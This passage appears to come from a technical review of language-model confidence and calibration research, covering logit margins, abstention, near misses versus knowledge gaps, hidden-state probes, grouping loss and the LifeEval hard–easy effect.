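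Qwen was so biased toward yes that the researchers kept only questions whose correct answer was yes. Such a bias usually makes a model's margin larger when it says yes, and yes was always correct on these questions, so the bias may explain part of Qwen's result. Gemini had no comparable bias and also answered questions whose correct answer was no, and its margin predicted correctness too.

Kumaran and colleagues do not count the missing folded-X pattern against their theory. A difference in contrast favours one answer over the other, but blur only removes information, and nobody knows how it affects the internal evidence the model uses to decide. The theory therefore makes no definite prediction for wrong answers.

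Research on human confidence supports this caution. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) shows by simulation that the pattern depends on the observer not knowing how hard each trial is. In the paper's example, a driver who has to tell whether a traffic light is red or green in heavy rain can see the rain and take the poor view into account.

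The effect is easy to calculate for the two lamps. If the observer knows the evidence strength on each trial but not its direction, the probability of being right is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × |Δ| × |d|))

An error at Δ = 0.5 has an average |d| of 0.64, which gives a confidence of 65%. At Δ = 2 the average is only 0.37, but the confidence is 82%, because even a small d is convincing when the observer knows the trial is easy. Ideal confidence on wrong answers can therefore rise as the evidence gets stronger. For an observer who did not know the strength, it would fall from 72% to 63%, and with partial knowledge of the difficulty it can stay flat.

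An observer can see how blurred an image is, so confidence on errors that stays flat as the evidence gets stronger is compatible with ideal confidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner found that results in human studies varied with the type of task. As the evidence got stronger, confidence on errors fell in tasks where the stimulus mixed evidence for both answers, such as comparing two rates of clicks. It rose in several tasks where a separate feature set the difficulty, such as how long an image stayed on the screen.

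The margin on these questions may instead be a heuristic score that predicts correctness without combining the evidence as probability theory would. Kumaran and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out. The model might use irrelevant information, ignore relevant information or weigh the evidence badly.

Older evidence from logic problems shows that irrelevant factors can affect a model's margin. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) measured confidence as the gap in log probability between the top two answers, after correcting for how likely each answer was to begin with. The gap was larger on correct answers, but it was generally smaller when a conclusion contradicted common beliefs, even though believability has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows from the premises.

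So far, Kumaran and colleagues have treated the folded-X as evidence for their theory when it appeared, without treating its absence as evidence against the theory. That is defensible for blurred scenes, but then these questions cannot support the theory either until someone works out what ideal confidence would look like on them.

### Abstaining below 60%

If the margin measures doubt, a model might use it to decide when to abstain from answering. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Qwen on the contrast task. After Qwen chose a patch, they showed it the image, the question and its answer again. They let it either give the user that answer or abstain, and told it to abstain unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being correct.

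Qwen had chosen correctly in 92.2% of trials, but it abstained in 87.7% of all trials. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, and the answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% in the instruction.

A 60% threshold makes sense if a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1.5, because the expected gain and loss are equal at 60% confidence. Under this rule, giving every answer would score about 0.81 points per question (0.922 − 1.5 × 0.078), while Qwen's actual choices scored about 0.12.

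Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal, which fairly describes the accuracy of the answers Qwen gave but not how many it gave. They compared Qwen's choices with a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest margins. The two agreed on 91.6% of trials, and the rule would have raised the accuracy of the given answers by only 0.05 percentage points. But high agreement is easy to reach when almost all answers are withheld, since two policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers independently would still agree on about 78% of trials.

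Qwen's abstentions provide better evidence. The margin predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the evidence strength, and combining the two raised the figure only to 0.843. Among images of similar difficulty, Qwen was also more likely to abstain when the margin was small. Its abstentions therefore followed its margin more closely than the objective difficulty. These are correlations, though, and the experiment did not alter the margin to test whether abstention would change.

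Qwen apparently did not treat 60% as a probability. The researchers chose the figure because Qwen answered nearly every question under more permissive prompts and almost none under stricter ones. The prompt also included a statement that abstaining would disappoint the user. Qwen ranked its answers well but put the threshold in the wrong place. A developer could correct this by using questions with known answers to set the threshold directly on the margin.

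### Probability or raw evidence

Even a perfect folded-X pattern would not show that the margin represents a probability, because the margin might instead represent the raw evidence, unadjusted for its reliability.

If two lamps always differ in brightness by exactly 1, and an observer measures the difference d as 1 with a noise standard deviation of 1, the log odds that the observer's choice is correct are 2, and the probability is 88%. If fog doubles the standard deviation, the log odds fall to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, although d is still 1. The fog would shrink a margin that represents a probability from 2 to 0.5, but would not change a margin that represents raw evidence.

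When reliability is constant, both kinds of margin rank the answers the same way and produce the same four signatures. Kumaran and colleagues varied only the evidence strength in their simple tasks, and they acknowledge that this cannot tell the two kinds apart. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* makes the same point about experiments on people. An experimenter has to vary the reliability of the evidence as well as its value to find out whether observers take their uncertainty into account.

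The folded-X is also a weak test of whether confidence is ideal. Adler and Ma showed in *Limitations of proposed signatures of Bayesian confidence* that the signatures they examined are neither necessary nor sufficient for ideal confidence. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, seven ways of calculating confidence, including the ideal calculation and the difference between the top two options, all predicted lower confidence on errors when the task was easier. This is expected of the top-two difference in a simple task with two answers, where any score that rises with |d| will produce the pattern.

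Kumaran and colleagues conclude only that, in simple tasks, the margin contains the information needed to calculate the probability that an answer is right. To calculate that probability for the picture tasks, they fitted a temperature on one set of trials. On 2,000 other trials per task, the resulting probabilities were well calibrated for Qwen. The fitted temperature would probably need to change if the images became noisier in a way the margin did not reflect.

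When evidence is given in words, a model's probabilities may not always follow how reliable that evidence is. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models evidence of differing quality along with a question. Stronger evidence raised their confidence as measured by stated scores or by agreement between repeated samples. However, GPT-4o's token probabilities did not follow the strength of the evidence when the researchers varied how specific it was or how credible its source was. Stronger evidence also did not always lead to more correct answers. The study is relevant to the margin because a less credible source weakens written evidence, much as fog weakens visual evidence. But it cannot settle whether the margin tracks the strength of evidence, because it does not use pairs of answers at a controlled distance from a boundary.

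### The step from one digit to two

The ratio of 8 to 12 is the same as the ratio of 6 to 9. If the margin depended only on that ratio, a model asked which number is larger should be equally confident about both pairs. But 8 has one digit and 12 has two, which might also affect the margin.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared pairs that straddle such a step with pairs that do not, at matched ratios. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly, and all four had larger average margins on the pairs that straddled the step:

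| Model | Mean margin, straddling pairs | Mean margin, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.39 | 7.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.59 | 10.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.63 | 8.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.94 | 20.70 |

The differences were clearest for pairs of numbers with larger ratios and generally absent for the closest pairs. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, had margins close to zero throughout and showed no reliable difference.

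The step also appears in the models' hidden states. In all six models that Cacioli examined, the distance between the hidden states of two numbers grew with their ratio, with an extra jump at 10 and a larger one at 100. There was no such jump at 15, or between temperatures that people call cold and hot, where the written form of the number does not change. A model did not need to be able to name the categories to show the step. When asked to sort numbers by digit count, only Gemma and Qwen switched categories at or near 10, yet Llama, which never switched, had the largest difference in margin.

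An intervention on Llama suggests that the jump can affect the margin, though mainly early in the computation. Cacioli shifted the hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the margin by about 0.62 at the fifth layer, but by only 0.02 at the sixteenth, where the jump was more pronounced.

The margin therefore depends on the form of the numbers as well as their ratio. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a two-digit whole number is always larger than a one-digit one, which makes the digit count good evidence of which number is larger. The effect on probability is also tiny. With two possible answers, Llama's average margins of 7.77 and 8.39 correspond to probabilities of 99.96% and 99.98%.

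These models made almost no errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra margin makes their confidence more accurate. Cacioli suggests a harder version that mixes formats, such as asking whether "nine" or 12 is larger. If models made enough mistakes on it, researchers could check whether they answer straddling pairs correctly more often than other pairs, as the larger margins imply.

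## Wrong answers with the right answer close behind

The margin measures how far the chosen answer leads the runner-up, whether or not the runner-up is correct. Suppose a model says that a writer was a citizen of Chile when he was a citizen of Argentina. The error is a near miss if Argentina was a close runner-up, and reflects a knowledge gap if Argentina was far down the model's list. Rewording the question or listing possible answers might be enough to correct a near miss, but a model with a knowledge gap needs the information from another source.

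Rana (2026) distinguishes near misses from knowledge gaps in *The Shape of Wisdom*, a preprint on four open models from 2024. After a model gets an open-ended question wrong, it receives the same question with four options, in four different orders. If it picks the right option in at least three orders, the error counts as a near miss. Otherwise it counts as a knowledge gap.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Near misses among wrong answers |
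|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 6% |

A model that picked at random each time would have about a 5% chance of passing this test (4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴). A model that always picked the first option would fail, because the right option is in each position exactly once.

However, the 5% figure holds only if the four picks are independent. A model that knows nothing about the writer but always prefers the most famous country on the list will pick the same option in every order, and that option will be right about one time in four. Even if every error made without real knowledge passed at that rate, luck would explain only a minority of the near misses in the three larger models. The 6% for Llama 3.2 1B is close to the rate for random picking, and may reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format as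 much as a lack of knowledge.

### Finding the right answer in the hidden states

Rana's next question was whether near misses already look different from gaps while the model processes the open question, before it sees any options. The 2,256 facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and had only 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Many questions therefore shared an answer, which made it possible to compare their hidden states. The method has five steps:

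1. Record the hidden state after each of the model's layers, at the end of the question, where the reply is about to begin.
2. Take the questions about half of the subjects. For each answer, average the hidden states of all the questions to which the model gave that answer, rightly or wrongly. This average is the answer's centroid.
3. For each question about the other half of the subjects, find the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind, such as the 24 countries. Readability is the share of questions for which this centroid belongs to the answer the model gives.
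4. Find the onset layer, where readability first gets halfway from chance to its peak.
5. For each wrong answer, sort the centroids by their distance from the hidden state at the onset layer, and note the rank of the right answer's centroid.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, readability rose abruptly from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. The other models had a similar jump, and the onset layer was between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. When Rana shuffled the answers among the questions, readability was only 6% to 8%. The spelling of the question, without any hidden states, gave 11% to 18%.

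A centroid evidently captures the answer more than the type of question. Centroids built from one type, such as questions about people's citizenship, also worked for other types, such as questions about towns or films. For Llama 3.1 8B, late in the network, using centroids from another type of question reduced readability only from 94% to 91%.

### Why confidence does not reveal a near miss

The right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses, depending on the model, and between 4 and 8 in knowledge gaps. Rana also ranked the candidates by the model's output probability for each one's first token, and measured confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in the reply. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating near misses from gaps.

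| Model | Rank in hidden states | Rank in output | Confidence in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The last row is the least certain because it is based on only a few dozen near misses. Llama 3.2 1B got roughly half of about 1,100 test questions wrong, and 6% of those errors were near misses.

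Confidence does poorly because it scores the words the model produced and carries little information about which answer came second. Suppose a model answers questions about two Argentines. For the first, it gives Chile 60%, Argentina 30% and Peru 2%. For the second, it gives Chile 60%, Peru 30% and Argentina 2%. Its confidence in "Chile" and the margin over the runner-up are the same both times, but the runner-up is the right answer only in the first case.

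Even with a more flexible score, confidence distinguished near misses from gaps less well than distances to the centroids did. A classifier that used the reply's log probability and length reached an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for one that used the distances. Among questions about countries alone, the AUROC of confidence ranged from 0.36 to 0.74, so higher confidence indicated near misses in some models and gaps in others.

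The comparison is uneven, though, because computing either rank requires the right answer. Someone who has the right answer doesn't need a warning that the model got it wrong, so neither rank is useful for flagging errors. Confidence is the only score of the three that a user could compute in practice.

### Moving a wrong answer to the right one

Rana also tested whether the model uses the centroids when it produces an answer. For each wrong answer, Rana replaced the hidden state at one layer with

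new state = old state + (centroid of the right answer − centroid of the given answer)

and let the model continue. At 90% of the way through the network, this corrected 97% of the wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, 94% in Qwen 2.5 and 83% in Llama 3.2 1B. Random moves of the same length produced the right answer in only 2% to 4% of cases, although they changed the reply in 14% to 34%. Before the onset layer, moving to the right centroid corrected at most 1%.

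These results do not show that the model already had the right answer available. Moving a state towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, so the move works whether or not the answer is true. The late moves are also large, at 42% to 49% of the state's length, and Rana accepts that they could write the answer directly into the output. The contrast in timing is better evidence that the model uses the centroids. In Llama 3.2 1B, moving the state by 17% of its length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer but at most 2% before it.

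Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give another reason not to treat an easy correction as a sign of knowledge. They put 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model didn't rank the right first token highest, they adjusted the final hidden state's component along that token's output vector to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of cases, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. But only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right, since the model still had to produce the remaining tokens itself.

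The researchers also tried to decode the right token from the middle layers. They called a failure readable if the right token scored higher there than each of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. Three decoding methods each found between 23% and 43% of failures readable, but all three agreed on only 10% to 16%. A decoder trained on random labels found 10% to 15% readable, about the rate expected by chance with eight other answers.

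If readable answers were close to coming out, they should have been easier to recover. Yet when Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, using the simplest of the three decoding methods, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original processed the final hidden state incorrectly, and the researchers withdrew its division of the models into two groups.)

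Prompts that differ only in format provide better evidence of near misses, because the right answer comes from the same model's response to the same question. For each model, the researchers found 18 to 45 cases where one format produced the right answer and another did not. They copied the hidden state three quarters of the way through the network from the successful prompt into the failing one. The right token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question.

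A bias toward common words may contribute to these errors but is probably not their main cause. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average hidden state already favoured the winning wrong token over the right one, and this tended to benefit tokens that were common in ordinary text. But removing the part of the hidden state associated with word frequency let the right token win in only 2% to 5% of cases.

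### Do the options give the answer away?

Rana's test for near misses gives the model four options, which it can use as cues. A model that only associates a name with Latin America can still pick Argentina from a list that also contains Japan, Poland and Kenya. The test would then count the model's error on the open question as a near miss, even though the model had never learned the exact fact.

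Rana took the ranks from the open question, so the right answer was already near the top before the model saw any options. This addresses part of the objection, because it means the near misses reflect something the model already had. However, that may be partial knowledge, since a vague association with Latin America would also put Argentina ahead of most of the 24 countries.

Two other objections are that 62 recurring answers are a small, closed set and that models with 1 to 9 billion parameters may not be typical. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) provide evidence relevant to all three objections in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (a different paper with the same main title). They tested 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters on trivia questions with no options and no fixed set of answers. People who cannot recall a word often find it when they hear its first sound. The researchers gave the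 models a similar cue, the first token of the right answer, and let them write the rest.

Excluding questions with single-token answers, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same proportion of them. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

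The cue corrected about two thirds of the errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. This result, from larger models and without a closed set of answers, fits Rana's finding that the right answer's rank separates near misses from gaps in knowledge.

A first token is still a cue, and a long one can almost reveal the answer. Sok and colleagues found that longer first tokens helped more, although even single characters helped on average. As a control, they compared the right start of an answer with wrong starts of the same type to which the model had given the same probability. The models continued the right start with more confidence, which suggests that they partly recognised it.

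Recognition did not help the models find the right start on their own. When the researchers had them search over possible first characters without giving them the right answer, accuracy improved little, because the models ranked their own wrong starts higher. First-token entropy predicted whether an answer was correct in all 16 models, with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. A model's uncertainty can therefore indicate an error without showing whether the right answer was close.

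### Hidden knowledge of answers a model does not give

A model may also carry information about the right answer that its output probabilities hardly reflect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure this by pairing every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and counting the pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output. Their hidden-state score came from a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on other questions to recognise right answers.

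One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

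Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's average score was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples and the researchers had to add it to the list.

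Such an answer is far behind at the output, so it is not a near miss in the sense of a small margin. This is compatible with Rana's result that the output rank is about as informative as the rank in the hidden states, because Rana ranked only 10 to 24 candidates. An answer with a probability of one in 100,000 can still come second on that list if the remaining candidates have even lower probabilities. A near miss by Rana's test can therefore lie far from the decision boundary.

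Hidden knowledge is also hard to exploit. Gekhman and colleagues had each model sample 1,000 answers and chose the one the probe scored highest. This raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

Multiple-choice questions remove that obstacle, because the right answer is always among the options. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option from a model's hidden states and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's own. The gains below are in percentage points.

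| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Probe's gain | Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 54.7% | +0.2 | 65.2% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | 58.6% | +3.4 | 59.9% | +2.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |

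Rana cites this study for the claim that the gap is near zero on knowledge tests. That is true of most of them, but Park and colleagues emphasise how widespread the gap is, because it is large on tests of truthfulness, bias and reasoning.

A model can have a gap near zero on knowledge tests and still make many near misses on open questions. A near miss is by definition an error that disappears when the prompt includes the options, so the model should already answer the question correctly on a multiple-choice test, and a probe would add little.

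The large gaps may partly reflect patterns the probes learned from the tests. On about half of the bias questions, the right choice is that the answer cannot be determined. Llama chose this option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the same kind of question could learn that this option is often right without using any information about the particular question. Most probes also transferred poorly to other tests, although one trained on TruthfulQA helped on the questions about age.

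### Long answers that are partly right

Rana's questions have one- or two-word answers, but a paragraph can contain several correct statements alongside a near miss and a knowledge gap. A single confidence score for the whole response doesn't show which claim is wrong. For example, a response with four claims at 95%, 95%, 95% and 15% confidence has the same 75% average as one with four claims at 75% each. A reader should check only the 15% claim in the first response but all four claims in the second.

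Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, score each claim in a response separately. A language model splits the response into statements of at most 15 words. Each statement gets a confidence score, which can combine how often the statement recurs when the model answers the same question again with how confident a model is in the statement when checking it in isolation. The researchers then adjust the scores with methods such as temperature scaling.

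The method improved calibration in some cases and made it much worse in others. The table shows the expected calibration error (lower is better).

| Model and test | Score for whole response | Same, with temperature scaling | Claim-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.200 |
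| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.412 |

In the best result, for GPT-4o on a set of trivia questions called TriviaQA, the claim-level method's scores matched average accuracy almost perfectly. But they were worse than the score of the whole response at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.623 compared with 0.765. The claim-level method's Brier score was also worse, at 0.208 compared with 0.163.

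The method also requires about six times as many model calls as a single response, and splitting errors affected roughly a tenth of the claims in a sample of 50 responses. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o often stated misconceptions fluently and with high confidence, and the claim-level scores for them were high too. Dividing a response more finely therefore cannot reveal errors the model makes confidently, though it can locate claims the model is unsure of.

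## How calibration changes when questions get harder and alternatives get closer

Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 80% confidence. Half compare cities of almost the same size, and 60 of those 100 are right. The other half are easy comparisons, and all 100 are right. Since 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%, are right, the expected calibration error is zero. Yet the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the close comparisons and underconfident by 20 points on the easy ones.

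### Errors that cancel out

Grouping loss measures the part of the error that this average hides. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known result that splits the expected Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the average squared gap between a confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Grouping loss is the average squared gap between that accuracy and each answer's own probability of being right. Irreducible loss remains even when each answer's confidence equals that probability, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right can still be wrong.

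In the example, the calibration loss is zero. Each answer's probability of being correct is either 60% or 100%, both 0.2 away from the stated 80%, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the close comparisons and zero on the easy ones, or 0.12 on average. The Brier score is therefore 0.16. A model that gave 60% to the close comparisons and 100% to the easy ones would also have zero calibration error, but its Brier score would be 0.12 instead of 0.16 and its AUROC would be 0.81 instead of 0.5.

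Nobody can observe the probability that a single answer is right, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide answers with the same confidence into groups and compare the groups' accuracy. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because it misses any variation within a group. Finding a fault near the decision boundary requires splitting the answers by closeness. If a researcher instead split the 200 comparisons by continent, and each continent had equal numbers of close and easy pairs, every group would be 80% right and the estimate would be zero.

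Language models show large differences in calibration between groups of questions. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by the agreement between repeated answers. Over the whole set, confidence was close to accuracy. It was less reliable for less famous people. Calibration differed even more by nationality, from satisfactory for Americans and French people to very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

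The estimated grouping loss on birth dates was still small, at 0.21 compared with a Brier score of 11.43 (both multiplied by 100). Grouping loss is an average, so a small group adds little to it even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated for that group. Chen and colleagues propose recalibrating each group separately, which improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

A simpler precaution is to calculate the calibration error for each group and average the results. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) does this for six subject areas so the easy ones do not dominate the result. For the 200 comparisons, this method gives an error of 20% instead of zero.

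*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines multicalibration as requiring a score to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. Close comparisons could be one of those groups, but a deployed system would need a way to recognise them. It can compute the margin from the logits, but it can only estimate how close two populations really are.

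Local calibration avoids fixed groups. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, calculate an error for each input from other inputs in the same confidence bin, giving more weight to those that a neural network represents similarly:

local calibration error = |weighted average of (confidence − outcome)|

The outcome is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. The result is the ordinary error of the whole bin if the neighbourhood is very wide, and the gap between one input's confidence and its outcome if the neighbourhood shrinks to that input.

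Luo and colleagues applied the measure to an image classifier. In its best-calibrated confidence bin, the average error was 0.0061, but the average local error was 0.0411, almost seven times as large. They conclude that the classifier was overconfident on some groups of similar images and underconfident on others, and that these errors cancelled out in the bin's average. Chance may account for some of the difference, because the number of right answers in a neighbourhood varies randomly. Even with perfect calibration, a neighbourhood of 25 equally weighted answers at 80% confidence would have an average local error of about 0.06.

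The neighbourhoods also have to group questions by how close their alternatives are. If a network places questions about the sizes of French cities near each other regardless of how much the compared cities differ in size, the local calibration error will average over close and easy comparisons, much as the ordinary calibration error does.

### The same question with less evidence

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) holds the question fixed and changes the evidence, which removes many of the other differences between hard and easy questions. It requires a model's confidence to change by as much as its chance of success does.

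Ordinary calibration does not require a model's confidence to track how its chance of answering a question correctly changes with the evidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly from one document, 50% from two and 80% from three. A confidence of 50% in all three cases is perfectly calibrated on average, but useless for deciding whether to look for another document. The mean squared error within the question is (0.3² + 0 + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.06, and Li and colleagues prove that calibration does not constrain this part of the error.

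One of their tests used questions that require facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. The model saw none, one, two or all of the relevant paragraphs. Unless the model saw only the question, the researchers added related but unhelpful paragraphs to bring the total to three, so the number of paragraphs didn't reveal how many were relevant. They sampled several answers for each set of evidence to estimate the model's success rate. Before the model answered, they asked it to choose between answering and seeking more information, and measured its confidence by applying softmax to the logits of the two choices.

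The table shows results for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column measures how well changes in confidence followed changes in the success rate (higher is better).

| Confidence score | Brier score | AUROC | Tracking of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability of choosing to answer | 0.182 | 0.738 | 0.274 |
| Stated confidence | 0.203 | 0.682 | 0.345 |
| Original probability, recalibrated | 0.123 | 0.738 | 0.423 |
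| After training on varied evidence | 0.092 | 0.830 | 0.717 |

Recalibration here means Platt scaling, which fits one curve to all the confidence scores. It cut the Brier score by about a third but left the AUROC unchanged because, like temperature scaling, it keeps the scores in the same order. Training the model on the success rates improved all three measures, which suggests that the evidence contained usable information about whether it was sufficient, and that the original confidence did not reflect this information. However, this training requires questions with known answers, and the success rates apply only to the model that produced them.

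### Guessing when someone will die

Removing a paragraph makes a question harder by an unknown amount. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test whose difficulty researchers can calculate exactly.

In a typical question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25. It also reports the probability that its guess is within a given radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the true age. A wider radius makes the same guess more likely to be right without changing anything else about the question.

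The true probability comes from official US life tables, which give the chance q that a person of a given sex and age dies within a year. For a guess k and radius r,

probability of being right = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of (chance of living to age i) × q at age i

The chance of living to age i is the product of the chances of surviving each year from the person's present age. For example, suppose a woman is 100 and her chances of dying at 100, 101 and 102 are 35%, 40% and 45% (invented figures). A guess of 101 with a radius of 1 covers all three ages, so its probability of being right is

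0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.79

Each question's ceiling is the probability that the best possible guess is right, and it averages 56.8% over the test. The researchers define difficulty as 1 minus this ceiling. They preregistered a plan to score each guess as right or wrong, and they list their use of life-table probabilities as a departure from it. The change removes luck from the scoring, so it probably makes the results more precise.

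The eleven models tested were released in 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best systems of late 2026. On the hardest questions, with a radius of 1 year, their average stated confidence was 34.2% but the true probability was only 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 percentage points. On the easiest, with a radius of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect.

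The table shows eight of the models. The slope measures how much overconfidence increases with difficulty. For a model whose guesses stay close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means confidence does not change with difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
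| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

The models made about equally good guesses, so they differed mainly in how well they judged those guesses. Claude Haiku 3 reported about 80% confidence on average, and its slope of almost 1 means the radius made hardly any difference.

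The first four models in the table are among the five that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for those five and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also used the confidence scale more finely, giving a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of their answers, compared with 91.4% for the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 18% of its answers.

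Some of the reasoning models may simply have recalled the life tables. Another model searched their written explanations for specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. Sonnet 3.7 still had a slope of 0.180 and an ECE of 0.040, so a model can do well without quoting the tables. The hard–easy pattern also remained among answers with no sign of the tables, although there were only 36 of these from o3 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

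LifeEval varies the radius of error that a question tolerates. This does not bring two answers closer together in the model, and the best guess is often the same age at every radius. The results are therefore about how confidence responds to difficulty in general, and nearness to a decision boundary is only one cause of difficulty.

The study's other tests suggest that, for calibration, how hard a question is for the particular model matters more than the question itself. On 86 logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1, which was right on 95% of the puzzles but still slightly overconfident, with confidence of almost 100%.

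### Can noise explain the hard–easy pattern?

A perfectly calibrated model can show the same pattern if its estimates of difficulty are imperfect. Suppose half the questions are hard, with a 50% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The model classifies each kind correctly 75% of the time. Among the questions it classifies as hard, the share of right answers is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% = 60%. Among those it classifies as easy, the share is 80%. A calibrated model therefore reports 60% confidence for the first group and 80% for the second.

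On the truly hard questions, the model reports 60% confidence three times in four and 80% otherwise. Its average confidence is therefore 65%, which is 15 points too high. On the truly easy questions, the average is 75%, which is 15 points too low. The model makes the best possible use of the information it has, and these errors appear only because the researcher sorts the questions by information the model lacks.

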